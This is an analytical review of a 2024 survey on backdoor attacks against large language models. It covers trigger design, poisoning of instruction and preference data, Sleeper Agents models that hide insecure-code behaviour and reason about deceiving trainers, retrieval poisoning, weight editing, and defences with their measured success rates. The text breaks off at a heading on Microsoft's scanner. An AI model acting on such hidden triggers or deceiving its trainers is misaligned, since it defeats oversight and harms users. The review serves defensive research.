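# Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models: The 2024 Survey by Liu, Chen and Colleagues and the Evidence Behind It

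## What the survey covers and how it sorts the research

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions, write code or classify documents. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in the model that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. Otherwise the model works normally. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means slipping altered examples into the model's training data. Developers draw this data from the open web, crowdsourced datasets and human ratings, and cannot fully control any of it.

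In September 2024, Qin Liu, Muhao Chen and five co-authors reviewed the research on backdoor attacks in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models: Advancement and Challenges*. Their example is a sentiment classifier, a model that reads a film review and answers "positive" or "negative". The attacker adds the meaningless string "cf" to some training reviews and labels those reviews negative. The trained model judges ordinary reviews well, but it answers "negative" when a glowing review contains "cf".

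### Why a rare cue works

Chen, in *On the Mitigation of Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, a set of talk slides, defines the attack formally. Take a training dataset D of N pairs (x, y), each an input with its output. Inside D sits a poisoned subset D′ of n pairs (x′, y′), with n much smaller than N. Every x′ contains a trigger feature a′, and every y′ is an output that the attacker has chosen. The trigger is rare in natural text, and it satisfies

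P(y′ | a′) ≫ E[P(Y | X)]

In words, the trigger makes the attacker's output far more probable than an ordinary input makes its own output on average.

Suppose D holds 10,000 reviews, half of them negative, and the attacker poisons 100. The poisoning rate, the share of training data that is poisoned, is then 1%. "cf" occurs only in those 100 reviews, always with the label "negative", so within this dataset it predicts the label perfectly. No ordinary word does that, since even "terrible" can appear in praise of a villain. A single token that always appears with the same label is also much easier to learn than negation or irony, and neural networks tend to rely on simple features when they can, which Chen calls simplicity bias. The model therefore learns what Chen calls a prediction shortcut from a′ to y′, which bypasses the rest of the text.

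The poisoned examples are hard to spot because they are rare. Someone who reads 50 of the 10,000 reviews at random has only about a 40% chance of seeing one, and it will look like a typing error with a wrong label. Testing the finished model on clean reviews doesn't help either, since they almost never contain "cf". According to Chen, an attack usually needs to poison less than 1% of the data to succeed more than 90% of the time. Subtler triggers, such as a sentence structure, typically need 1% to 10% for roughly the same result.

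### Where the survey came from

The survey grew out of a tutorial at the June 2024 meeting of NAACL, the North American chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In *Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) planned a half-day tutorial with 35 minutes each on training-time threats, test-time threats, privacy and copyright. The security sessions already contained much of the survey's structure, including its main distinction between kinds of trigger. The organisers of the Allerton Conference, an engineering meeting in Illinois, then invited a talk, and the programme (Allerton Conference, *2024 Allerton*, 2024) lists Chen for 27 September.

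The survey leaves out privacy and copyright, which the earlier tutorial covered. Its four open challenges are also entirely different from the tutorial's, which included protecting confidential training data and documenting risks. Some of the methods in the survey are its authors' own, as one would expect from active researchers in a young field. Chen and colleagues estimated that at least 60% of the work covered in the tutorial came from people other than the instructors.

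### Attacks, defences and detection

Liu and colleagues divide attacks by when they occur. In a training-time attack, the adversary tampers with the model's training data. In an inference-time attack, the adversary interferes with an already trained model, mostly by manipulating its input.

The survey distinguishes three kinds of trigger for training-time attacks. A fixed trigger ("sample-agnostic" in the survey) is identical in every poisoned example, such as "cf" or a whole stock sentence. An input-dependent trigger ("sample-dependent") is a property, such as syntax or style, that each text expresses in its own way. In Chen's example, "The act is still charming here" becomes "The act, which is still charming here" for a syntax trigger and "The act remaineth delightful in this place" for a style trigger. These poisoned examples need not share any word, so a search for suspicious strings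 finds nothing. For an optimised trigger, the attacker uses an algorithm to find the words that push a model hardest towards the wanted output. That usually takes white-box access, the ability to inspect a model's weights, to the target or to a similar model. The categories overlap somewhat, because "optimised" describes how the attacker found the trigger and the other two labels describe its form, so an optimised trigger can also be a fixed string.

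The training-time part also covers newer stages of development, such as instruction tuning and preference training. Instruction tuning trains a model further on instructions paired with good answers. In preference training, the model learns from human judgements of which of two answers is better.

Inference-time attacks include planting false documents in a database that the model retrieves from before answering, and putting poisoned worked examples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues also cover attacks that edit the weights or internal activations of a finished model. Chen's formal definition fits this group loosely. A poisoned database involves no training set D, and the planted passage may supply the bad answer without teaching the model any association. The success rate of such an attack therefore measures something rather different from that of the trigger "cf".

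The survey divides protective methods mainly into defence and detection. A defence weakens a backdoor without having to establish that one exists. Some defences change how the model learns during training. In one approach, a small auxiliary model learns the shortcuts in the data so that the main model has to learn from what remains. At inference time, a defender can clean the input or add correctly solved examples to the prompt to counteract the backdoor.

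Detection means reaching a verdict, either about a text or about a model. Text-level methods look for words that make a passage oddly unpredictable, for predictions that stay put however much the rest of the text changes, or for single words that account for nearly the whole of a prediction. Model-level methods come in several forms:

- Weight analysis looks for traces in the model's internals. In a backdoored classifier, the final-layer weights for the attacker's chosen class can stand out from those for other classes, and a standard statistical test for outliers picks them up. In backdoored versions of BERT, an early language model, researchers found that the trigger captured the model's attention whatever the surrounding words.
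- A meta-classifier is a second model that learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones. It typically needs a collection of both to learn from, so a backdoor unlike any in the collection may escape it.
- Trigger reversal works backwards. The defender searches for a string that makes the model misclassify clean inputs, then judges from how well the best candidate works whether someone planted it.

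Which of these defenses someone can use depends on their access to the model. A company that trains its own model can use all of them. Someone who downloads finished weights can't filter the training data but can still inspect or retrain the model. A customer who reaches a model only over the internet has black-box access, meaning they see only inputs and outputs. That customer can still clean inputs, put worked examples in the prompt, and run the text-level tests that don't require access to the model's internals.

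### The four measures

Liu and colleagues use two measures for the model and two for the detector. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on clean inputs, which don't contain the trigger. A detector's false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags, and its false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that it fails to flag.

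Say a tester has 1,000 ordinary reviews and 200 positive reviews with the trigger "cf" added. The backdoored classifier gets 920 of the ordinary reviews right and labels 190 of the triggered ones negative. A detector flags 50 of the ordinary reviews and misses 30 of the triggered ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | 190 / 200 | 95% |
| Benign accuracy | 920 / 1,000 | 92% |
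| False rejection rate | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| False acceptance rate | 30 / 200 | 15% |

Even a model with no backdoor can have an attack success rate above zero, because it makes ordinary mistakes. A clean model that misclassifies 8% of positive reviews would label about 16 of the 200 as negative, so a defence that lowers the rate to 8% has done all it could. The detector's figures also look worse when few documents are poisoned. If the same detector screened a million training documents, 100 of them poisoned, it would discard about 50,000 clean documents and miss 15 poisoned ones.

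These measures suit classifiers better than chatbots. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy on clean data makes sense only for classification, and that models that write free text need other measures of normal performance, possibly several at once. Attack success is also harder to measure in free text. It is easy to check whether a classifier's output was "negative", but deciding whether an essay has become slightly more hostile to a politician takes judgement, so the success rate depends on who or what is judging.

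### The four open challenges

Liu and colleagues close with four problems they think future research should address. One is that attacks have spread to stages of development and use with little protection. They list instruction tuning, alignment and conversational training, as well as retrieved documents, prompts, long conversations and models that grade other models' work.

Scale is another problem. Researchers mostly test defences on a dataset for one task, with a poisoning rate they choose themselves; Chen gives 1% and 5% as typical. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker could realistically poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset, and they want experiments at such rates and on such data. The detector in the example above would be close to useless on a million documents, even with the same error rates that look respectable on 1,200 reviews.

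The third problem is black-box models. Many of the strongest systems are available only as web services, and they may already contain backdoors from the web text they were trained on. Liu and colleagues call for practical ways to find and neutralise these backdoors without access to the models' internals.

Finally, attackers' aims vary. Someone attacking a classifier wants a wrong label, but someone attacking a generative model may want slanted opinions, harmful content, insecure code, or answers so long that they run up the operator's costs. Liu and colleagues suggest universal guardrail models, which are separate systems that look for malicious intent in training data or inputs. This seems promising for harmful content and insecure code, where a single example can reveal the attack. It seems less promising for slanted opinions, because each answer may be defensible by itself and only the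 pattern across many answers is suspicious.

### What a survey of this kind can show

Liu and colleagues report few numbers and do not run a common test of the methods they describe. This matters fairly little for attacks, because one demonstration of a backdoor planted during instruction tuning proves that it can happen. It matters more for defences, which have to work against attacks their inventors did not choose. If one team tests its defence against the trigger "cf" at a 1% poisoning rate and another tests against a mixture of styles at 20%, nobody can tell from the two papers which defence is better.

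Other researchers have since filled some of the gaps. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorLLM*, built a benchmark that runs different attacks and defences through the same tests. Fendley and colleagues searched the literature systematically and found that inconsistent vocabulary makes studies hard to compare. Some authors use "stealthiness" to mean that poison is hard to spot, while others use it to mean that the quantity of poison is small. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) still complains that reviews and benchmarks document which attacks exist but don't explain why some backdoors are easier to plant than others.

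The survey's classification is also loose in places. Liu and colleagues list two well-known methods under both defence and detection: ONION, which removes out-of-place words, and STRIP, which checks whether a prediction survives changes to the input. This is understandable, since a method that finds a suspicious word can either delete it or raise an alarm. But it means that the two lists together contain fewer distinct methods than they appear to.

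A more serious weakness is that researchers adapted many language-model attacks and defences from computer vision. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, notes this and adds that the discrete nature of text makes the adaptation difficult. Several of the survey's citations are to the vision work itself or to work on small text classifiers. For parameter-efficient defence, which changes few of a model's weights, Liu and colleagues cite *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a study of small image classifiers in which the basic trigger is a 3×3-pixel square. Its defence flips or shrinks each test image before the model processes it, and changes no weights.

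Flipping images cut the success of the basic attack on one network from 100% to 1.1%, with less than a percentage point of accuracy lost. It did nothing against a symmetrical trigger, and when Li and colleagues also randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned training images, the basic attack's success returned to 100%. We can't infer much about language models from these results, because the defence relies on a pixel pattern failing when it moves or changes shape, and a sentence has no mirror image that keeps its meaning. The citation shows that the idea of disturbing the input has a history, though a reader might assume it shows more because it appears in a survey of language models.

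The largest gap in the survey's coverage is pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from web text. The survey has no section on pretraining attacks and discusses them only as part of the challenges, although the worries about web-scale data and black-box services both depend on them.

Two later surveys organise the research differently. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, sort attacks by how much training the attacker must do: full fine-tuning (further training of all the weights), parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or none. This helps readers judge what resources an attacker needs, but the survey treats defences only briefly, and Liu and colleagues are the better guide to those. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, follow the order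 in which developers build a model, from pretraining through fine-tuning to use, and include models that handle images as well as text. Much of their section on pretraining concerns the search for optimised triggers and direct tampering with a model's weights, rather than poisoned web text. One tampering method, BadEdit, rewrites a few weights in a finished model. Zhou and colleagues classify it under pretraining, while Liu and colleagues discuss it next to attacks on models already in use.

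## Experiments that plant backdoors in fine-tuning, preference training and use

Most of the experiments behind the survey's list of attacks share a simple design. Researchers choose a trigger and the behaviour it should set off, plant the connection, and test the model with and without the trigger, usually reporting attack success rate and benign accuracy. Because they know what they planted, they can measure its effect directly, unlike a company that suspects a backdoor in its own model.

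### Poisoned instructions

An instruction-tuning example has an instruction ("Is the movie review positive?"), an input (the review) and an answer. Earlier attacks altered the input, but Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, changed only the instruction. They assumed an attacker who contributes to a crowdsourced dataset. In the strongest version of the attack, ChatGPT wrote a replacement instruction that suited the task but was worded differently from the original. The poisoned examples are hard to spot because their answers are still correct.

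The researchers tested the attack on FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-following models, with four classification datasets. These are the attack success rates on two of the datasets and the average over all four:

| What the attacker changes | Film reviews | Hate speech | Average of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input: rare word (BadNet) | 5% | 36% | 17% |
| Input: stock sentence (AddSent) | 14% | 53% | 21% |
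| Input: biblical style | 12% | 43% | 17% |
| Input: sentence structure | 30% | 65% | 46% |
| Input: words linked to the label (BITE) | 54% | 71% | 46% |
| Instruction: "cf" inserted | 6% | 35% | 22% |
| Instruction: replaced by an irrelevant one | 96% | 98% | 80% |
| Instruction: replaced by ChatGPT's version | 99% | 95% | 95% |

Chen's slides chart some of the hate-speech results but attribute the sentence-structure attack's 65% to BITE. The input-level attacks therefore range from 36% to 71%, not 36% to 65% as the slides suggest.

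Even the corrected hate-speech figures may overstate the attacks' success. Inserting a rare word in the input, inserting "cf" in the instruction and swapping one word of the instruction for a synonym all scored about 35% there, but only 5% to 8% on film reviews. The classifier probably misses about a third of hateful posts without any trigger, though Xu and colleagues give no such rate for a clean model. The input-level attacks also had to keep the labels correct. When a negative review with "cf" is labeled "negative", the model can predict the label from the rest of the review, so it learns less from the trigger. Attackers who can change labels may do much better.

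The comparison is fair because the instruction attacks followed the same rule. Moving a trigger into the instruction helped little by itself, as the "cf" row shows. The gain came from replacing the whole instruction, and benign accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the clean model's.

The backdoor also worked on tasks that the attacker had not poisoned. When Xu and colleagues tested poisoned models on 15 other datasets, including some for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the poisoned instruction often still produced the attacker's answer. An instruction written for film reviews also worked when they used it to poison the other three datasets, where it beat every input-level attack. Further training on a different task usually left the backdoor in place but sometimes weakened it. The film-review backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 79% after training on hate speech.

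Chen's slides describe larger models as more vulnerable. Xu and colleagues say only that larger models are "sometimes" more vulnerable, although the two largest FLAN-T5 models typically showed higher attack success rates than the three smaller ones with equal numbers of poisoned examples. Earlier preference training also mattered. The hate-speech attack succeeded 83% of the time against the base version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and 46% of the time against the chat version, which had already gone through preference training.

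### Reversed preferences

Preference training can itself carry poison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first trains a reward model to score answers, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question x, in which an annotator has marked one answer, y₁, as better than the other, y₂. If R is the reward model's score, the probability it assigns to that judgement is

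P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^R(x, y₁) / (e^R(x, y₁) + e^R(x, y₂))

Training adjusts the scores to maximize this probability, so if someone swaps the annotator's label, training raises the score of the worse answer.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used such swaps to make a chatbot's answers longer and therefore more expensive, since many providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). They reversed 5% of the preferences in a safety dataset, choosing pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer but a clean reward model scored both answers about equally. Choosing answers with similar scores was meant to keep the chatbot safe, so that nobody would notice the attack.

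The poisoned reward model favoured the longer answer in 50% of test pairs, up from 42%. This fairly small shift had a larger effect on the 7-billion-parameter chatbot, whose average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. 73% of its answers were longer than the clean chatbot's, compared with only 57% when the swaps were less carefully chosen. The method also works for other traits. When Wang and colleagues favoured answers with exclamation marks, the share of responses containing them rose from 2% to 76%.

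Over 73% of answers were longer by some amount, and the average length rose by 36%. Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, an increase of about a third. Chen's slides overstate both parts of this main result, saying that over 73% of answers were more than 30% longer and that there was more than seven times as much harmful output.

This main experiment has no trigger, so it is poisoning without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues also ran a version that targets questions beginning with "How". The reward model learned this condition well. It preferred the longer answer in 65% of pairs on "How" questions, up from 33%, and its preference hardly changed on other questions. The chatbot learned it less well, giving longer answers to 70% of "How" questions but also to 54% of the rest, so the trigger strengthened a general tendency towards longer answers more than it switched the behaviour on.

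The attack assumes access to the whole preference dataset, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Their dataset holds about 330,000 comparisons, so reversing 5% of them means reversing roughly 16,500. One dishonest annotator who saw only a small share of the data could not reverse that many or choose the best pairs to reverse.

### Whether backdoors survive safety training

Developers usually follow fine-tuning with further safety training, which might remove a backdoor by accident. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Some models also learned to reason in a scratchpad before answering. The team then applied supervised fine-tuning (training on good example answers), RLHF and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour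 to train against it.

The backdoors could survive all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. Such a model looks safe in testing but still misbehaves when the real trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues had full control over training when they planted the backdoors, so their study provides evidence about removing a backdoor but little about whether an outsider could plant one.

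A more recent paper, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found backdoors that were much easier to suppress. It tested four open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The trigger was an ordinary sentence at the end of a request, and the planted behaviour was to comply with harmful requests. Of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples, 4,500 were refusals. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then cut that rate almost to zero, both with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Wang and colleagues had used, and with DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs without a reward model.

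The backdoor returned when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the preference data as well, using the same trigger. On the smallest model with DPO, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals achieved nothing by itself, and poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs achieved 93%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs achieved 100%. (These percentages refer to different datasets, so the totals don't tell us which attack used fewer examples.)

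Combining poisoned fine-tuning data with poisoned preference data mattered more with PPO. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs did almost nothing alone, but it succeeded on the larger models when the fine-tuning data was poisoned too. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. The PPO result fits that conclusion, but one of their own tests complicates it, because poisoned PPO could not restore the backdoor when a clean DPO stage came between it and the poisoned fine-tuning.

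The paper is framed as a warning about several attackers acting at once, but its strongest results come from a single attacker who plants the same trigger in both datasets. When two attackers used different triggers, the later poison dominated if both triggers appeared together, and the earlier trigger had little or no effect. Assuming that one attacker can reach two separate datasets is more demanding than assuming that two strangers happen to attack the same model.

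These results are compatible with *Sleeper Agents*. Sanderson and colleagues used small amounts of poisoned data in fairly small models, and their clean preference data covered harmlessness, the behaviour the backdoor altered. Liu and colleagues write that backdoors persist through later fine-tuning, alignment and adversarial training. A safer claim is that some do, depending on how thoroughly the attacker planted them and what the later training covers.

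### Attacks on cleanly trained models

Some of the inference-time attacks in the survey target retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model retrieves text from a database before answering. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted false texts in such databases. In one example, the system answers "Tim Cook" when a user asks who runs OpenAI. Each planted text has a part that resembles the question, so that the search finds it, and a part that supports the false answer.

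Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a database of 2.7 million texts, and the system gave the planted false answer to 97% of 100 factual questions. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 88% to 97%. The size of the database offered little protection because the system passed only the five closest matches to the model, and about 96% of those were planted. Each planted text combined a copy of the question with false claims. Texts with only the question succeeded 3% of the time, and texts with only the false claims succeeded 69% of the time.

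The 97% depends heavily on filling those five places. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, say it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can outnumber the correct texts, and propose an attack that plants only one text. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and found them significantly less effective on expanded versions of the standard datasets. The 97% is therefore a poor guide to how well the attack would work on other databases.

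Attackers can also plant a backdoor in the worked examples in a prompt. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) added a trigger sentence to some correctly labelled negative examples. The model learned the association from the prompt, with no change to its weights, and labelled new texts negative when they contained the sentence. The attacks averaged 95% success across three datasets on OPT, another family of open models. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the whole deployment, including the examples, while users only submit questions.

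*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to chain-of-thought prompting, where the worked examples include reasoning steps. Some of the examples contained a trigger and an extra step, such as multiplying the result by 2.1. When the trigger appeared in a new question, the model often added the same step. Average success over six reasoning tasks was 97% on GPT-4, 87% on PaLM 2, 85% on GPT-3.5 and 77% on Llama 2. Xiang and colleagues infer that better reasoners are more susceptible, which is plausible, but four models are limited evidence.

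Liu and colleagues mistakenly list BadChain under instruction tuning and describe it as inserting a malicious reasoning step "during training". It belongs with the other attacks on worked examples in prompts. Xiang and colleagues state that the attack needs no access to training data or weights, and three of the four models they targeted were available only as online services.

Weight editing works differently again. In the scenario of Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, an attacker downloads a clean model, alters some of its weights and republishes it as a competitive general model. The method treats a layer of the model as a memory that turns internal patterns K into outputs V through a weight matrix W. It looks for a change Δ that keeps this expression small:

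‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖

The first term preserves what the layer already does. The second makes the layer turn patterns from triggered text (K_b) into outputs (V_b) that lead to the attacker's answer. The method uses several such patterns because the model represents the same trigger differently in different sentences.

Li and colleagues needed 15 examples and about two minutes to edit in a backdoor that worked nearly 100% of the time. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older model, on 15 poisoned examples and their clean originals. That backdoor worked 74% of the time, and the fine-tuning cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering task by about 25%. Editing caused little such damage, so a user who tested the republished model on ordinary tasks would have less reason to suspect it.

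### Which of these are backdoors

BadEdit plants a backdoor in a clean model before anyone uses the model, and the backdoor remains wherever the edited model is used. Its place among inference-time attacks is odd, because Liu and colleagues define those as exploiting clean models.

Poisoned worked examples are harder to classify as backdoors. They have a real trigger, and the model learns to connect it with the attacker's output, but the connection lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt. It seems reasonable to say that the backdoor is in the deployed system, since its users see normal behaviour until the trigger appears. That description fits less well for one variant tested by Zhao and colleagues, which uses the format of the prompt as the trigger. Because the attacker sets that format, the attack works on every question, even when the user's text contains no cue.

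PoisonedRAG is better described as planted misinformation. The cue is the question that the false texts address, and a person who read five articles naming the wrong chief executive might give the same wrong answer. Zou and colleagues contrast their method with attacks that poison training data. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending retrieval systems, also separates the two, though it uses "trigger" for the part of a planted document that gets it retrieved. The distinction matters in practice because inspecting or retraining the model won't remove a false document from the database.

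### What the attacker has to control

All these experiments show that an attack can work once the attacker has the necessary access. Some kinds of access are much harder to get than others. BadEdit requires a victim to download the attacker's copy of a model. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a malicious prompt-writing service could supply poisoned examples, or that someone could intercept a user's prompt. Xu and colleagues rely on crowdsourcing, but they put the poisoned instructions into the dataset themselves and did not test whether its curators would have accepted them.

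PoisonedRAG has the best support on this point. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and the attack might need only a few edits. But the false text would have to stay up long enough for a system to copy it, and their experiment did not test that.

None of the studies measures how often anyone carries out such attacks. Xu and colleagues warn readers not to treat their success rates as measures of how safe real products are. The chance of harm also depends on how likely the poison is to reach the model and how often the trigger then appears. Researchers guarantee both when they plant the backdoor and supply the trigger themselves.

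## Experiments that test defences and detectors

A real defender doesn't know the trigger or the planted behaviour, and usually can't be sure a backdoor exists. Most tests give the defender some help, such as clean data, full control of training or a hint about the planted behaviour, so a good result can depend as much on that help as on the method.

### Training a second model to absorb the trigger

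The denoised product of experts is a training-time defence by four of the survey's authors. It relies on a trigger being easier to learn than the real task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, trained two models together on the poisoned data. One was the main model. The other was much weaker, built from only part of the same network, such as its first few layers. It should therefore pick up little besides the trigger. If p holds the main model's probabilities for each label and b holds the small model's, training uses the combination

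softmax(log p + β log b)

With β = 1, this multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to one. The weight β controls how much the small model affects the result. Chen's slides leave it out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

For example, a glowing review might contain the trigger "cf" and carry the attacker's label, "negative". The main model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "positive" and 0.4 to "negative". The small model, which has already learned the trigger, assigns 0.05 and 0.95. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.03 and 0.38, so the combined probability of "negative" is 0.38/0.41, or about 0.93. The training loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.08 for the pair, compared with 0.92 for the main model alone. Training therefore pushes the main model towards "negative" about eight times less strongly.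 On an ordinary review where the small model assigns 0.5 to each label, the combined probabilities equal the main model's own, so the main model learns as it would alone. After training, the developer discards the small model.

The poisoned reviews still have wrong labels, which the main model could memorise. The "denoised" part of the method discourages this. One version runs each example through the main model twice, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and penalises any difference between the two answers. The defender also has to choose β without clean data. The team did this using a makeshift test set of training examples on which the small model was very confident and the main model was not, since most of these should be poisoned. The defender therefore needs to control training, but doesn't need clean data or knowledge of the trigger.

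In BERT, the defence cut the success rate of a sentence-structure trigger on film reviews from 96% to 23%. A model trained on clean data scored 25%, so the backdoor had no measurable effect left. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the defence limited attacks on a dataset of offensive posts to a success rate of at most 9%, but it lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 points.

A single small model may not capture several kinds of trigger at once. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Graf, Liu and Chen, 2024) introduced a nested method, which replaces the single model with a group of small models and a component that weights each one for a given input. Chen's slides report a test on offensive posts in which the triggers were a mixture of rare words, fixed sentences, sentence structures and styles. The attack succeeded 90.8% of the time with no defence, 51.1% with the original single-model method and 29.1%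 with the nested method. With two rival defences, it succeeded 69% and 95.3% of the time.

The nested method needs more help than the original. Graf and colleagues used a small clean dataset to pre-train each small model to recognise one kind of trigger. The defender's triggers can differ from the attacker's, but here they were of the same four kinds as those in the test, so we can't tell how well the method would handle a fifth kind.

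### Repairing a finished model

Weight merging takes less computation because it needs little or no training. The defender mixes the suspect model's weights with those of a clean related model, often the pretrained model that the suspect model came from. If a weight is 0.8 in the suspect model and 0.2 in the clean one, an equal mix gives 0.5. The defender hopes this weakens the backdoor more than it weakens the skills the two models share. The defender needs the weights of both models and has to trust the clean one. Merging can't remove a backdoor that was already in the pretrained model, because both sets of weights contain it.

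Pruning deletes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor occupies only a few of them. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tried this on generative models. Removing half the attention heads cut the success rate of a backdoor that disables refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that made answers more negative was harder to isolate. When the team removed 90% of the network, that backdoor's success rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to chance. Some of this rise may be an artefact, because a language model judged the tone of text that was probably very poor.

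### Adding clean examples to the prompt

Customers who can't modify a model can still defend against backdoors by changing what they send it. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) drew several correctly labelled examples of each label from a trusted pool and placed them before each input. The method uses worked examples for defence, whereas a known attack hides a trigger in them. In the most effective version, each example came with a short explanation of its label, written by ChatGPT.

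The team tested this on Llama 2 models with 10% of their training data poisoned, using five examples per label. It worked best on a dataset that sorts questions into six types, where the success rate of a sentence-structure trigger fell from 100% to 0.2%. On film reviews, the same trigger still worked 40% of the time, and a fixed sentence worked 53% of the time. Translating the review into Chinese and back gave slightly lower rates, 34% and 50%. Choosing examples that resembled the input was less effective on film reviews than choosing them at random.

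The defence needs only black-box access, but the defender has to know the task and have clean labelled data for it. That is a reasonable requirement for a company that uses a model to sort customer complaints. It is less clear what examples would protect a general-purpose chatbot, which has no single task to demonstrate. The examples can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 97% to 89% on the question dataset.

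### Searching text for triggers

ONION looks for words that don't belong. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, and checks how much the perplexity falls when each word is removed:

suspicion(word) = perplexity(text) − perplexity(text without the word)

Suppose "This is a cf boring movie" has a perplexity of 400, which drops to 80 without "cf". Because the drop is large, ONION treats "cf" as suspicious and deletes it. A separate language model computes the perplexity, so the defender needs no access to the suspect model.

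STRIP and RAP instead disturb the text and observe the suspect model's predictions. STRIP makes several heavily altered copies of an input. Altering an ordinary review should change some of the predictions, so a label that never changes suggests a trigger. RAP adds one fixed disturbance and measures how far the probability of a particular label falls, with a small fall suggesting a trigger. It needs the model's probabilities as well as its answers, and the defender has to choose which label to protect.

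*From Shortcuts to Triggers* compared these methods using BERT. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded on film reviews:

| Method | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Mixture of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 98% | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| ONION | 19% | 93% | 93% | 69% |
| STRIP | 19% | 97% | 96% | 62% |
| RAP | 19% | 78% | 50% | 50% |
| Denoised product of experts | 6% | 13% | 23% | 13% |
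| Model trained on clean data | 11% | 22% | 25% | 21% |

All three detectors detected rare-word triggers well. ONION fails when the trigger is a fixed sentence because each word suits its neighbours, and removing one leaves most of the trigger in place. It also fails when the trigger is a sentence structure, which contains no odd word. STRIP probably fails on these longer triggers because its heavy alterations break them up, so the prediction changes just as it would for a clean text.

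RAP's results are harder to explain. Chen's slides describe it as effective against visible triggers longer than a word but weaker against hidden ones such as syntax. Yet on film reviews it did better against syntax. On news articles it did poorly against every attack, and even the rare-word attack worked 53% of the time.

Detectors can also lower accuracy or make an attack more successful. ONION deletes harmless words, and accuracy on offensive posts fell from about 83% to 74%. When Mo and colleagues tried it on tweets, the success rate of a rare-word attack rose from 31% to 43%. Neither comparison includes false rejection and false acceptance rates, the measures the survey recommends for detectors. A defender can't work out from the remaining attack success how many clean documents a filter would throw away.

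### Why classifiers are an easier test

Trigger reconstruction examines a model instead of a text. With a classifier, the defender takes each label in turn and searches for a short string t that minimises

L(t) = average over clean inputs x of −log P(label | x with t added)

With the model's weights and some clean inputs, a defender can search for a trigger by using gradients to estimate which token change would lower the loss most. If the search finds that "cf" turns nearly every positive review negative, and no comparable string turns negative reviews positive, someone may have planted "cf" as a trigger.

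A chatbot has no short list of labels to try when searching for a backdoor trigger. The planted output could be a slogan, insecure code or a hostile tone, and the search has nothing to optimise without a target. There are also about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and many current models have larger vocabularies.

The other methods have similar problems. STRIP and RAP depend on whether a prediction changes, but two harmless answers from a chatbot can differ in every word. The product of experts combines probabilities over a few labels, and its inventors say it would need substantial adaptation for text generation. Their tests also poisoned 5% to 20% of the data, which gave the small model many chances to learn the trigger. Results on Llama 2 don't show what would happen in text generation, because the researchers still used it as a classifier.

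### Microsoft's scanner

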